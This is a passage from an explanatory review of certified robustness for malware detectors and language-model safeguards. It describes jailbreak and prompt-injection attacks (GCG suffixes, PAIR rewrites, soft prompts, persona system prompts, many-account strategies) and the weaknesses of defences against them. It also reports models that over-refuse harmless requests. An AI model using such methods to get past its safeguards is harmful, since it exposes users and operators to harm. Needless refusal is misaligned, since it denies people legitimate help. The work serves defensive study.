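| Verified training, one branch | 0.56% | 99.7% | 91.9% | 85.3% | 0% |
| Verified training, one branch and any insertion | 1.89% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 58.6% | 89.0% |
| Monotone decision trees | 1.78% | 7.7% | 99.0% | 0% | 99.0% |

Verified training multiplied the ordinary network's false-alarm rate by eight in one case and 27 in the other. The rates all still look low, but the increase could mean many more false alarms for a mail service whose attachments are nearly all harmless.

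Adversarial training produced no certificates for insertion, even though a gradient attack restricted to one branch failed on 84.6% of the files. Either better attacks exist or the intervals are too loose to rule them out.

Verified training against simple operations also made unrestricted attacks harder. An improved version of EvadeML, the attack that breeds PDF variants, eventually got every file past the model with verified one-branch training, but it had to change as many as 475 features in a file, compared with 133 for the ordinary network.

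### Properties that hold for every input

The percentages in the PDF table describe one set of test files, and next year's malware may look different. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2021) instead proves statements about all possible feature vectors. Some of these statements depend on how much it costs to change a feature. In 6,125 underground forum posts offering Twitter accounts for sale, the average price was $1,598 for accounts with names of up to four characters and $298 for those with longer names. Accounts with more followers also cost more, while editing a profile description costs almost nothing.

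They trained a detector of spam accounts to satisfy five properties:

- Monotonicity: raising certain features, such as the number of accounts followed, never lowers the spam score. For others, such as the number of followers, raising them never increases it.
- Stability: changing one cheap feature moves the score by at most a fixed amount.
- High confidence: if the detector is at least 98% confident that an account is spam, changing any single cheap feature can't reverse the verdict.
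- Redundancy: reversing such a verdict requires changes in at least two groups of cheap features.
- Small neighbourhood: small changes to all features at once have a limited effect on the score. This is a norm ball with each feature scaled by how much it normally varies.

The detector is a collection of if-then rules whose values add up to a score. A solver looks for a pair of inputs that violates a property. If it finds one, training continues with an extra constraint that excludes the pair, and the cycle repeats until the solver proves that no violation exists. This process took a median of 29 hours for the spam-account detectors, while ordinary training took about a minute.

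Enforcing all five properties reduced the share of spam accounts the detector caught from 87.0% to 81.6% and raised false alarms from 2.3% to 2.4%. The researchers also trained a detector for websites that secretly use visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. Enforcing four properties in that detector raised false alarms from 0.3% to 3.2% without reducing detection.

A property can hold for every input and still give little protection. For example, a detector that never flags anything is monotone. The high-confidence property also does not cover an attacker who changes several easily changed features together, though the redundancy property covers some of those cases.

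### What monotone detectors give up

If the attacker can only raise features, monotonicity alone guarantees that a detected file stays detected, however large the changes. Giving ordinary components zero weight makes the toy detector monotone. This defeats padding but, as before, causes false alarms. For example, the score of a harmless file at (2, 10, 0) rises from −1 to 4.

Changing the threshold would not solve the problem. Suppose another malicious file has the vector (2, 1, 0), which scored 3.5 on the original detector. An attacker can add nine components to give it the same vector as the harmless file, (2, 10, 0). A detector limited to these three features then cannot distinguish the two files, so it must either miss the padded malware or flag the harmless program. The original detector classified both files correctly only as long as nobody padded the malware.

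How much monotonicity reduces detection in practice depends on the data. The monotone trees in the PDF table did well on a small collection of files. In the same 2019 work, Chen and colleagues report that an earlier monotone malware detector caught only 62% of malware in a test on more than 1.1 million programs that respected the order in which they appeared. Monotonicity had lowered that rate by 13%.

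### Ordering programs by reachability

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, make the argument general. Let $M$ be the list of operations available to the attacker, and write

$$P \preceq_M P'$$

if some sequence of those operations turns program $P$ into $P'$. Every program can reach itself, and if $P$ can reach $P'$ and $P'$ can reach $P''$, then $P$ can reach $P''$. Some pairs of programs can't reach each other in either direction, while others can reach each other both ways. The programs that $P$ can reach are its reachable set.

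A detector with feature map $\varphi$, score $f$ and threshold $\tau$ is robust against $M$ if no sequence of operations turns a flagged program into an unflagged one:

$$P \preceq_M P' \text{ and } f(\varphi(P)) \geq \tau \implies f(\varphi(P')) \geq \tau$$

Their first proposition gives two conditions that together guarantee this. The feature map must be monotone, meaning the attacker's operations never lower any feature. The classifier must also be monotone, meaning raising features never lowers the score.

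To prove it, suppose the detector flags $P$ and the attacker turns $P$ into $P'$. By the first condition, every feature of $P'$ is at least as large as the same feature of $P$. By the second, $f(\varphi(P')) \geq f(\varphi(P))$. Since $f(\varphi(P)) \geq \tau$, the detector also flags $P'$. The proof doesn't depend on the number of operations or the distance between the vectors.

The second proposition is a converse. Every robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone classifier on suitable features. The simplest proof uses the detector's own verdict as the only feature, equal to 1 if it flags the program and 0 if it doesn't. Because the detector is robust, no operation in $M$ can lower this feature from 1 to 0. The rule "flag the program if the feature is 1" is therefore monotone, and it gives the same verdicts as the original detector.

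So monotonicity doesn't rule out any robust detector, provided the features are right. But the proposition doesn't help find those features, because this construction starts from a robust detector.

### Learning what attackers can change

ERDALT, which Gimenez and colleagues built on this idea, is designed to learn suitable features from examples of attacks. Suppose an attacker can replace a call to the Windows function CreateFile with an equivalent call to CreateFileEx. This lowers one count by 1 and raises the other by 1, so a monotone detector can't safely use either count alone, but it can use their sum, which stays the same.

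ERDALT's first layer computes such weighted sums. Training pushes the layer to give a non-negative output for every feature change seen in the example attacks, and a monotone network then classifies the layer's output. If the attacker has finitely many possible feature changes and the layer gives a non-negative output for all of them, the detector is provably robust, because any sequence of operations adds up some of these changes and so can't lower the layer's total output.

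The toy detector shows what a defender gains from knowing the attacker's operations. The attacker described earlier can add components only in packages of five, and each package includes one suspicious call, so adding a package changes the vector by (1, 5, 0). If the weight on components is −0.4, each package changes the score by $2 - 0.4 \times 5 = 0$, so this attacker can never lower the score.

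| Weight on components | Score of malicious file (2, 1, 1) | Attacker adding packages | Attacker adding single components | Score of harmless file (2, 10, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 4.5 | Evades with 4 | Evades with 4 | −1 |
| −0.4 | 4.6 | Never evades | Evades with 5 | 0 |
| 0 | 5 | Never evades | Never evades | 4 (false alarm) |

The middle detector avoids the false alarm and has a guarantee at any distance, but only against the attacker who adds packages.

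ERDALT itself has no certificate, because its 1,033 example attacks may not include everything an attacker can do. The proof also assumes that there are finitely many distinct feature changes, which is doubtful when side effects vary from program to program. The researchers tested ERDALT by running eight automated attacks on 200 malicious files, with a limit of 60 seconds per attack. In the table, AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random malicious file a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 50%.

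| Detector | AUC | Files that no attack got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, EMBER features | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone network, EMBER features | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| ERDALT | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| ERDALT with adversarial training | 85.5% | 100% |
| Random forest, only features that no example attack lowered | 95.2% | 100% |
| Monotone trees, 40 hand-picked features | 76.2% | 100% |

The monotone network did worse than the ordinary one because many EMBER features can decrease when an attacker adds content to a file. For example, adding text lowers the relative frequency of every byte value that the text doesn't contain. A monotone classifier guarantees robustness to added content only if its features are monotone too.

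ERDALT improved on the ordinary network in both columns, but discarding the features that attacks had lowered and training a random forest on the rest worked better still. Only the last detector in the table has a proof, which covers attackers who can't lower its 40 features, but this detector is much worse at separating malware from harmless programs. The other perfect scores come from short attacks on 200 files, and a longer or different attack might succeed.

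### Operations missing from the list

Each of these guarantees covers only the operations on its list. The monotone PDF trees had certificates against any insertion for 99% of malicious test files. Chen and colleagues then designed an attack that moves the exploit to another place in the document that can trigger it and deletes other parts. The attack evaded the detector with every file they tried, changing at most about ten features. The certificates were still valid because they did not cover moves or deletions.

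Another of their attacks only inserted material, but it inserted the malicious objects into a harmless PDF. The monotone detector caught 48.8% of these files. Its guarantee applies to any file an attacker makes by adding to one that the detector already flags. This attack left out the rest of the original malware, which probably included some of what had made it look suspicious.

An attacker with the source code has more operations available. Gimenez and colleagues chose their 40 features, such as the number of imported functions, because they are hard to reduce automatically in a compiled program. With the source code, an attacker can remove an import and recompile the program. Criminals who rent malware may receive only the compiled version, so the same certificate could hold against them and fail against the developer who supplies them. In the toy example, a developer might rewrite the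 malware to need only one suspicious call and no launcher. The new file's vector is (1, 1, 0), which scores 2 on the monotone detector and evades it.

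## Guarantees for language models that bound edits or embeddings

Companies train language models to refuse harmful requests, and many also filter what users type. A jailbreak is an input that gets past these safeguards. The attacker manipulates the prompt, the text that the model receives. The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The features are the embeddings, long lists of numbers that the model looks up, one for each token.

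Researchers have bounded attacks on prompts either by limiting how many tokens or characters the attacker adds or replaces, or by limiting how far the embeddings move. The second bound is a norm ball much like the one used for images. Either kind of guarantee has to pass the containment test, meaning that the prompts attackers write must stay inside the bound.

### Erasing tokens and checking the rest

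In 2023, researchers showed that adding about 20 odd-looking tokens to a harmful request could make a model comply. They found the tokens with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search that uses a model's gradients to choose replacements, much like the byte search used against Gmail. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents a defence against such attacks called erase-and-check. It relies on a safety filter, which can be any program that labels text harmful or safe. Erase-and-check runs the filter on the full prompt and on every version made by erasing a permitted choice of tokens, and rejects the prompt if the filter labels any of these texts harmful.

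The permitted choices depend on where the attacker may add tokens. The last column gives the number of texts to check when the prompt has 100 tokens and the attacker may have added up to three of them.

| Mode | What the attacker may add | What the procedure erases | Texts to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | Tokens at the end | The last one, two or three tokens | 4 |
| Insertion | One block of tokens anywhere | Every block of up to three tokens | 298 |
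| Infusion | Tokens scattered anywhere | Every set of up to three tokens | 166,751 |

The infusion count is the number of ways to choose zero, one, two or three tokens out of 100:

$$1 + 100 + 4{,}950 + 161{,}700 = 166{,}751$$

Allowing six scattered tokens would raise it to about 1.27 billion.

The certificate holds because the procedure tries every permitted erasure of up to $d$ tokens. Suppose the filter flags a harmful prompt $P$, and the attacker adds at most $d$ tokens to it in a way the mode allows. One of the erasures removes exactly those tokens, leaving $P$. The filter flags $P$, so the procedure rejects the altered prompt without having to work out which tokens the attacker added.

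Some filters, such as a language model prompted to classify text, can give different answers for the same prompt. For these filters, the same argument shows that the procedure rejects the altered prompt at least as often as the filter flags $P$. The certified detection rate is therefore the filter's detection rate on unaltered harmful prompts, which can be calculated without running an attack. Kumar and colleagues measured 92% with the language model Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 test prompts with DistilBERT, a smaller model that they had trained for the task. Without erase-and-check, 12 GCG tokens were enough to reduce DistilBERT's detection rate to zero.

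The certificate doesn't cover false alarms, and each extra check can cause one. They were rare in the experiments. Training on shortened versions of safe prompts helped DistilBERT accept 98.3% of safe prompts even when the procedure erased blocks of up to 30 tokens. Time was the greater problem in infusion mode, where allowing for six added tokens took 28 seconds per prompt.

Some false alarms are unavoidable, however good the filter is. Erasing three words from "How do I write a report about ransomware?" leaves "How do I write ransomware?" If the filter flags the second, the procedure in insertion mode must also reject the first. The monotone malware detectors raised false alarms for the same reason.

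Kumar and colleagues also tested faster versions without a certificate. Checking a random 30% of the shortened texts caught over 90% of GCG prompts in suffix mode, but this sampling can miss the one erasure the proof depends on.

### Prompts that the filter misses

The certificate covers additions to a harmful prompt that the filter already catches, but an attacker can instead write a new prompt that the filter misses. Because the attacker didn't add text to a prompt the filter catches, there is no original for erasure to recover. The PDF attack that placed malicious objects in a harmless document got around a guarantee in a similar way.

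The 92% and 100% also depend on the starting prompts, which come from AdvBench, a public collection of mostly undisguised harmful requests. Someone trying to get past a filter has good reason to phrase the request differently, but Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the harmful request itself to future work. A role-play script wrapped around a request can also easily exceed the permitted number of tokens, which puts it outside the guarantee.

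### SmoothLLM and fragile attacks

SmoothLLM, which Alexander Robey and colleagues proposed in 2023, relies on the fact that GCG suffixes often stop working when a few characters change. It makes $N$ copies of the prompt, randomly changes a share of the characters in each, and runs the language model on all of them. A separate program classifies each response as a successful jailbreak or not, and SmoothLLM returns a response that agrees with the majority.

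SmoothLLM resembles the randomized smoothing used for images, but its certificate relies on an assumption about the attack, while the image certificate makes no assumption about how the attacker chose the change. SmoothLLM assumes that the attack is "$k$-unstable", meaning that it always fails once at least $k$ characters of its suffix have changed. The rest of the proof is a calculation of how often random changes alter at least $k$ characters of the suffix.

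Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two models with about 7 billion parameters and found that it doesn't hold. As they changed more characters, the attacks succeeded less often, but the success rate fell gradually and did not reach zero. For GCG suffixes on Llama 2, with randomly chosen characters replaced, they fitted the curve

$$\text{success rate} \approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013$$

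On this curve, 1.3% of attacks would survive any number of changes. The guarantee therefore assumes only that an attack is "$(k, \varepsilon)$-unstable", meaning that it succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$ if at least $k$ characters of the suffix have changed.

Suppose SmoothLLM changes $c$ characters in each copy of an $n$-character prompt whose suffix has $s$ characters, and let $H$ be the number of changes that land in the suffix. One copy then defeats the attack with probability at least

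$$(1-\varepsilon)\,P(H \geq k), \qquad \text{where } P(H = j) = \binom{s}{j}\binom{n-s}{c-j} \Big/ \binom{n}{c}$$

In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked case, a 240-character prompt has a 100-character suffix, and SmoothLLM changes 24 characters per copy. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the fitted curve gives $k = 6$. The probability of at least six changes in the suffix is about 0.978, so each copy defeats the attack with probability at least 0.93. A majority vote over three copies would then succeed at least 98.6% of the time, and one over the ten copies they suggest would succeed more than 99.99% of the time.

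These percentages are too optimistic if some suffixes are more likely to survive than others, because the fitted success rate is an average over many attacks. Voting works as calculated if every suffix survives 5% of the time, but the average would also be 5% if one suffix in 20 always survived and the rest never did. Adding more copies would not stop the suffix that always survives.

An attacker could look for such suffixes deliberately, but the certificate assumes that the attacker does not adapt to the defence. The certificate also fits reworded requests poorly, because they needn't contain a fragile suffix, and a request in ordinary English usually keeps its meaning after a few typing errors. Kumarappan and Mehrotra found that prompts from PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, needed a larger $k$ than GCG suffixes did. Their certificate is a useful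 estimate for a known kind of attack, but it isn't a proof about every prompt in a stated set.

### Counting replaced tokens

Erase-and-check allows for added tokens but not replaced ones. A certificate that allowed replacements would seem to cover rewording, but a made-up pair of sentences shows the difficulty:

- Tell me the recipe for the secret sauce.
- How is that sauce nobody talks about made?

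The two sentences express the same request but have different words in all eight positions. A certificate for eight word replacements around the first sentence would cover the second, but it would also cover every other eight-word sentence, so a filter with that certificate would have to flag them all.

Replacing even one word can change the correct answer. "How do I get rid of wasps?" and "How do I get rid of witnesses?" differ by one word. A filter that correctly flags only the second question can't have a certificate for one replacement at either. Large norm balls around images had the same problem.

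Two certificates published in 2026 nevertheless count replacements. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, hide a random selection of the user's tokens from the model, repeat this many times, and take a vote between refusing and complying. They also train the model to judge requests with tokens missing. Suppose the user's text has $N$ tokens, the model sees $k$ of them each time, and the attacker has replaced $r$. The share of votes cast without seeing any replaced token is

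$$\rho = \frac{\binom{N-r}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

In the worst case, the attacker controls all the other votes. Moving a share $1-\rho$ of the votes from one side to the other changes the margin by twice that share, so the original margin must exceed $2(1-\rho)$.

Cheng and colleagues derive this condition in their proof, but their theorem and algorithm mistakenly use $1-2\rho$, which is smaller by exactly 1. In their preferred setting, the model sees 70% of the tokens, so even a single replaced token appears in 70% of the votes, and $\rho$ is 0.3. The condition they derived would then require a margin above 1.4, but a unanimous vote has a margin of only 1. The method therefore can't certify any replacement at this setting, although the paper reports a median radius of eight tokens.

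If the model saw only 10% of the tokens, the defence could certify robustness to up to six replacements in a 100-token prompt. But at that setting the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, falls from 67.9% to 34.2%. The defence may still work in practice, since the measured results don't depend on the theorem. With 70% of tokens visible, GCG's success rate fell from 84.2% to 1.2%.

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) replaces random words with synonyms, discards the variants whose meaning seems to have changed, and takes a vote on the rest. It requires a margin of more than $2\gamma(1-\rho)$, where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, describes how stable the model's answer is under changes that preserve meaning. A value of $\gamma$ below 1 therefore assumes that the attacker can't control every vote in which a replaced word appears, so the guarantee doesn't cover the worst case.

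Even so, the reported radii are small, averaging 1.58 words for film-review sentences, 3.51 for news articles and 1.16 for school maths problems. They also count only changes made after a language model has cut the text down to its most informative words. An attacker edits the full text, where changing one word might lead the model to keep a different selection. Wang and colleagues' guarantee can therefore cover a synonym or two in the shortened text, but not a request rewritten from scratch.

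### Training on perturbed embeddings

Adversarial training for language models has the same cost problem as it has for malware. Computing one GCG suffix during training can take thousands of runs of the model. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, move the embeddings instead. Their attack may add a vector $\delta_i$ to the embedding of each token $i$, provided that

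$$\|\delta_i\|_2 \leq \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } i$$

They set $\varepsilon$ to between 5% and 10% of the average length of the model's embeddings. Ten gradient steps find a perturbation that makes a harmful answer more likely. Training then makes a refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely under that perturbation. The whole process took about 299 times less computation than R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG suffixes.

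Most of the vectors in this ball don't correspond to any text. Llama 2 7B's 32,000 token embeddings are isolated points in a 4,096-dimensional space. If the distance between two embeddings of average length is at most 10% of that length, the angle between them is less than 6 degrees. The embeddings of different words are usually much farther apart, so the ball around a prompt probably contains no other prompt. The toy malware detector's certified ball had the same defect.

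Real attacks also fall outside the ball because the training attack only moves existing vectors. A suffix adds new vectors after them, and a long rewrite changes nearly every token and usually the number of tokens.

Training on perturbations within the norm ball still made models more robust. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the same fine-tuning without the perturbations did not, so the perturbations were responsible. PAIR succeeded on 10% of 40 harmful requests against their Zephyr model, compared with 40% after R2D2 training. One version of Phi-3-Mini withstood all three main attacks on every request. But PAIR still often succeeded against the Phi-3-Mini and Mistral-7B models trained with their other method.

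Simple changes in phrasing could also bypass the training. While chatting with the trained models, Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that the models refused requests phrased as commands but often answered the same requests when they began with "Could you please". This happened with both harmful and harmless requests. The training data consisted largely of commands, so the models had partly learned to refuse requests because they were phrased that way.

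### Adding paraphrases

*MIXAT* (2025) describes a way to combine the two approaches. Its training attack first rewrites the harmful request in words, using a set of persuasion strategies called PAP, and then perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten text. If $R(x)$ is the set of rewrites of a request $x$, the training set is

$$\{x' + \delta : x' \in R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2 \leq \varepsilon\}$$

The balls are as small as before, but many now surround texts that an attacker might send. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model. Each attack was tested on 40 harmful requests, so one request is 2.5 points. The "any attack" column counts a request if at least one attack in the full test succeeded on it, including several attacks that the table omits. The last column comes from XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

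| Training | GCG suffixes | PAP rewrites | PAIR rewrites | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 57.5% | 82.5% | 100% | 99.2% |
| Perturbed embeddings only | 5% | 30% | 72.5% | 92.5% | 52.4% |
| Rewrites only | 67.5% | 10% | 50% | 85% | 71.6% |
| Perturbed rewrites (MixAT) | 5% | 0% | 7.5% | 15% | 40.4% |
| MixAT with some GCG suffixes | 2.5% | 0% | 5% | 5% | 46.8% |

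Perturbing embeddings nearly stopped the suffix attacks but did little against PAIR. Training on rewrites had almost no effect on suffix attacks. Both results match experience with malware, where a training attack helped most when it changed the same things as the real attack. Combining the two methods worked better than using either alone, including against PAIR, which the training had not used.

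On Llama 3, perturbing the rewritten requests themselves worked better than alternating between rewritten requests and perturbed originals. At least one attack succeeded on 25% of requests with MixAT, which perturbs the rewrites, and on 37.5% with the alternating variant. The figure was 52.5% when all the attacks were prepared in advance on the untrained model, so it also helped to keep updating the attacks as the model improved.

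The MixAT model answered only 40.4% of the harmless requests in XSTest, so part of its robustness probably comes from refusing anything that sounds suspicious. A knowledge test can easily miss this problem, since the model's MMLU score fell only from 77.7% to 75.6%. Adding GCG suffixes improved robustness further but raised the estimated training cost from $30 to $243.

### Perturbing the meaning of a sentence

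Work on prompt injection offers a more favourable result for feature-space training. In such an attack, a third party plants instructions in content that a language model reads while working for someone else, such as a web page or an email. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) describes a detector that examines each sentence of such content and removes the suspicious ones before the model sees them. Vorobeychik also worked on the PDF experiments that compared feature-space with realizable training.

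The detector uses a separate model that turns a whole passage into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The detector's features for a sentence are the vector for that sentence alone and the change the sentence makes to the vector for the user's request and the full document. The change is meant to capture whether the sentence fits its context. For example, an instruction to send money might be normal in a document about paying a bill but out of place in a restaurant review.

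The researchers hardened the detector in two ways. One moved the vectors of malicious sentences within an $L_\infty$ ball whose radius was 25% of the average feature size, without checking whether any sentence had the resulting vector. The other used up to 21 paraphrases of each malicious instruction, written by a language model. They varied how much weight the attacked examples had in training. In the test, another language model rewrote each injection over six rounds, using feedback from the defended system. The benchmarks were AgentDojo, which has fairly short tasks, and AgentDyn, which has longer ones. The columns for completed tasks show results from runs without an attack.

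| Detector | AgentDojo, attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo, tasks completed | AgentDyn, attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn, tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 65.8% | 35.1% | 46.7% |
| Not hardened | 8.0% | 57.6% | 8.6% | 36.7% |
| Perturbed vectors, weight 1% | 4.2% | 49.4% | 6.9% | 24.7% |
| Paraphrases, weight 1% | 3.8% | 50.5% | 6.5% | 26.1% |
| Perturbed vectors, weight 5% | 2.1% | 44.0% | 2.9% | 7.0% |
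| Paraphrases, weight 5% | 0% | 41.7% | 1.6% | 3.3% |

At a weight of 1%, the two methods gave nearly the same security, with paraphrases slightly ahead. Most of the protection came from the unhardened detector. Hardening roughly halved the number of attacks that still succeeded on AgentDojo but helped less on AgentDyn, and it reduced the number of legitimate tasks the system completed on both.

A defender could also make the detector stricter by lowering its threshold, without any adversarial training. On AgentDyn, with the threshold lowered from 0.5 to 0.25, the detector let through 6.9% of attacks and 18.3% of tasks were completed. Training on perturbed vectors gave the same security with 24.7% of tasks completed, so it did more than make the detector stricter.

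Perturbed vectors may have worked better here than in the MixAT experiments because the features are different. A token's embedding depends on the token itself, so a paraphrase replaces the vectors completely. A sentence embedding is designed to be similar for sentences with similar meanings, so a paraphrase may move it only a little. If so, the feature map contributes to the defense by bringing the attacker's options closer together. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the two experiments also differ in their attacks and tasks.

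They suggest that the result could make certified defences from other fields usable against prompt injection. A certificate around a sentence's vector would cover any paraphrase whose vector fell inside the ball, but somebody would have to show that the attacker's paraphrases fall inside. A low success rate in a test doesn't prove that.

### When the attacker has the model

Because an open-weight model's parameters are public, an attacker can download it, skip the step that turns tokens into vectors, and give the model any vectors at all. The objection that most perturbed embeddings match no text therefore holds only if the attacker has to enter text. On an open-weight model the feature-space attack is realizable, just as an attack on pixel values is realizable for someone who can upload an image file. A failure inside the embedding ball is then a working attack, even if it might have no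 practical importance for a model that accepts only text.

But such an attacker has no reason to stay inside the ball. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) left the harmful request unchanged and added freely chosen vectors of any size. They attacked four open models, each with about 7 billion parameters, and got past the refusals for at least 99.4% of the requests. This count is generous because it includes a request if any response produced during the search lacked a refusal phrase. In one case, counting a single response per request lowered the rate from 100% to 68.5%, which would still be a serious failure for a safeguard.

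Adversarial training within a small ball might make such attacks harder, but it can't rule them out when the vectors can be any size. Erase-and-check and SmoothLLM, which check or vary the prompt, offer even less protection because they run outside the model, and anyone running their own copy can leave them out.

The attacker can also train the model further until it stops refusing. Schwinn and colleagues found that their attack needed less compute than further training and was at least as successful. A certificate that assumes fixed parameters doesn't apply to a retrained model, whatever inputs the certificate covers.

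## What a claim of jailbreak robustness has to specify

An image classifier should give a slightly altered photograph of a cat the same label as the original, so the right answer depends on where the attacker started. By contrast, if a model should never give instructions for building a bomb, no prompt should make it do so. A jailbreak prompt has no original content to keep, so the attacker has no reason to stay close to any particular text, and researchers almost always let the attacker write anything. Rando and colleagues use this difference to explain why jailbreak research has nothing like the norm ball.

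The reachable set is then every prompt the service accepts, and certificates that allow for a few token edits around a known request leave out nearly all of it. A claim can instead limit what the attacker spends:

$$P(\text{attacker obtains } H) \leq q \quad \text{for every attack within budget } B$$

A claim of jailbreak robustness can cover any prompt, but it means little until somebody defines $H$, the outcome the safeguards should prevent, and $B$, the attack budget. The budget covers the attacker's queries, accounts, time, skill and money.

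### Whether the problem is well defined

Rando and colleagues doubt that anyone has defined $H$ properly. "Harmful" has no formal meaning, so researchers usually ask another language model to judge the responses. These judges make mistakes, and attackers can fool them. If a defence filters responses with a model similar to the judge, it may score almost perfectly because both models miss the same harmful answers. It is also unclear which attacks should count. A user can paste harmful text into a prompt and ask the model to repeat it, which produces forbidden text but gives the user no new information.

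Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) independently reached similar conclusions in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. They note that some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it. The score therefore mixes how well a safeguard withstands attack with whether the developer wanted that safeguard. They recommend measuring one kind of harm at a time, on open models, so that other researchers can repeat the tests.

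They also point out that a useful check for attacks on image classifiers doesn't work for language models. An attacker who can change an image without limit can always fool the classifier, so if an unlimited attack fails, something is wrong with the test. Automated attacks on language models often fail even with no limit on the prompt, so a failed attack is much weaker evidence of robustness than it would be for an image classifier.

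Rando and colleagues consider the reply that researchers gave up toy problems on purpose, to study real attackers. They agree that demonstrating a real vulnerability is worthwhile even if nobody can define the harm precisely, but they think narrow, formal problems are better for scientific progress. They also consider the reply that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, since the defender can block a forbidden output without working out what the prompt meant. They answer that an attacker can break a harmful request into questions that look harmless, and that later attacks defeated similar detectors for images.

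Others argue that newer models are harder to attack, or that layers of safeguards can make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues accept that the average case may have improved, but they see little improvement in the worst case and worry that complicated, secret defences are hard to test. Still, both of the arguments they are answering fit a claim about the attacker's budget, which doesn't require every attack to fail. A safeguard that stops everyone who has less than a month to work on an attack would be useful even if an expert team could eventually get past it.

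The premise that a forbidden output is always forbidden is only roughly true. OpenAI has trained its GPT-6 Astra model to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. The same answer can therefore be acceptable for one account but not another, so $H$ has to include who is asking.

### Refusals, harmful text and real help

A jailbreak's measured success rate can depend heavily on what counts as success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three open models, using 50 harmful requests. One scoring method counted any response without a refusal phrase as a success. Another had a language model check whether the response was specific and convincing. Translating the requests into less common languages, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, worked 96.0% of the time by the first measure and 2.7% by the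 second. The researchers read 50 of the responses from one model and found that 31 had just translated the request back into English. They had no human labels for the full set, so the lower figure may also be inexact, but the higher one counts many responses that were no use to an attacker.

It is harder to measure whether a response would really help an attacker than whether its text is harmful. A response can be specific and convincing but wrong, and as Rando and colleagues note, people without expertise have trouble telling whether bomb-making instructions would work. Jailbreaks can also make a model less capable, which would give attackers worse answers. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this loss at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. Across 28 jailbreaks and five benchmarks, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1%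 of its performance on average, while the much stronger Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% at its highest reasoning setting. The researchers advise developers not to count on this loss when arguing that a model is safe.

What counts as help also depends on what the attacker could get elsewhere. When the cybersecurity classifiers on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 detect a relevant request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. The classifiers prevent help beyond what Opus 4.8 would give, which is a sensible aim but not the same as preventing all help.

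### Access and prior context

A claim also has to specify what the attacker can access. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes customers who can only send queries from customers who can upload data to train their own version of a model. Robustness against the first group doesn't imply robustness against the second, who may be able to train the model to stop refusing. Even among customers who can only send queries, some can write the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts.

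Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, found that ordinary system prompts can greatly change how often a jailbreak succeeds. They prepared attacks on seven open models with no special instructions in place, then sent the same attacks after giving each model one of five personality descriptions, such as conscientious or extraverted, none of which mentioned safety. For one attack on Llama 2 7B, the success rate rose from 2% to 58%. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality description made the model easier to attack. Without an attack, the models refused every harmful request in every condition.

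Park and colleagues therefore write the attack success rate as a function of three things:

$$\text{ASR}(m, a, s)$$

where $m$ is the model, $a$ the attack and $s$ the operational state, meaning the condition that earlier instructions and conversation have put the model in. Most published figures hold for only one value of $s$. An attacker who can write the system prompt can choose $s$, so the relevant figure for that attacker is the highest rate over all available states.

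Adding a personality sometimes made a model safer, once lowering the attack success rate from 54% to 2%. No personality was safest for every model and attack, so an operator can't solve the problem by picking a good one. In a further test, 15 role descriptions that users had shared online changed a 14% success rate by between −10 and +50 percentage points. The models in the main test were small (7 to 13 billion parameters) and mostly a few years old, and current commercial systems may be more stable. But the study probably understates what an attacker could do with these models, because nobody tailored the attacks to the new instructions.

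### Attempts and accounts

Suppose a jailbreak attempt succeeds with probability 0.1%, which sounds very safe. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

The operator can respond by closing accounts. If each failed attempt has a 5% chance of getting the account closed, an account lasts for about 20 attempts on average. The attacker can go on only if an attempt fails and the account survives, which has probability $0.999 \times 0.95 = 0.949$. The chance that an account ever succeeds is therefore

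$$\frac{0.001}{1 - 0.999 \times 0.95} \approx 2\%$$

This is much better for the operator than 63%. But an attacker with 50 accounts gets back to $1 - (1 - 0.0196)^{50} \approx 63\%$, since 50 accounts with about 20 attempts each allow roughly 1,000 attempts.

| Chance that a failed attempt closes the account | Success per account | Accounts needed for a 63% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.0% | 50 |
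| 20% | 0.5% | 200 |
| 50% | 0.2% | 500 |

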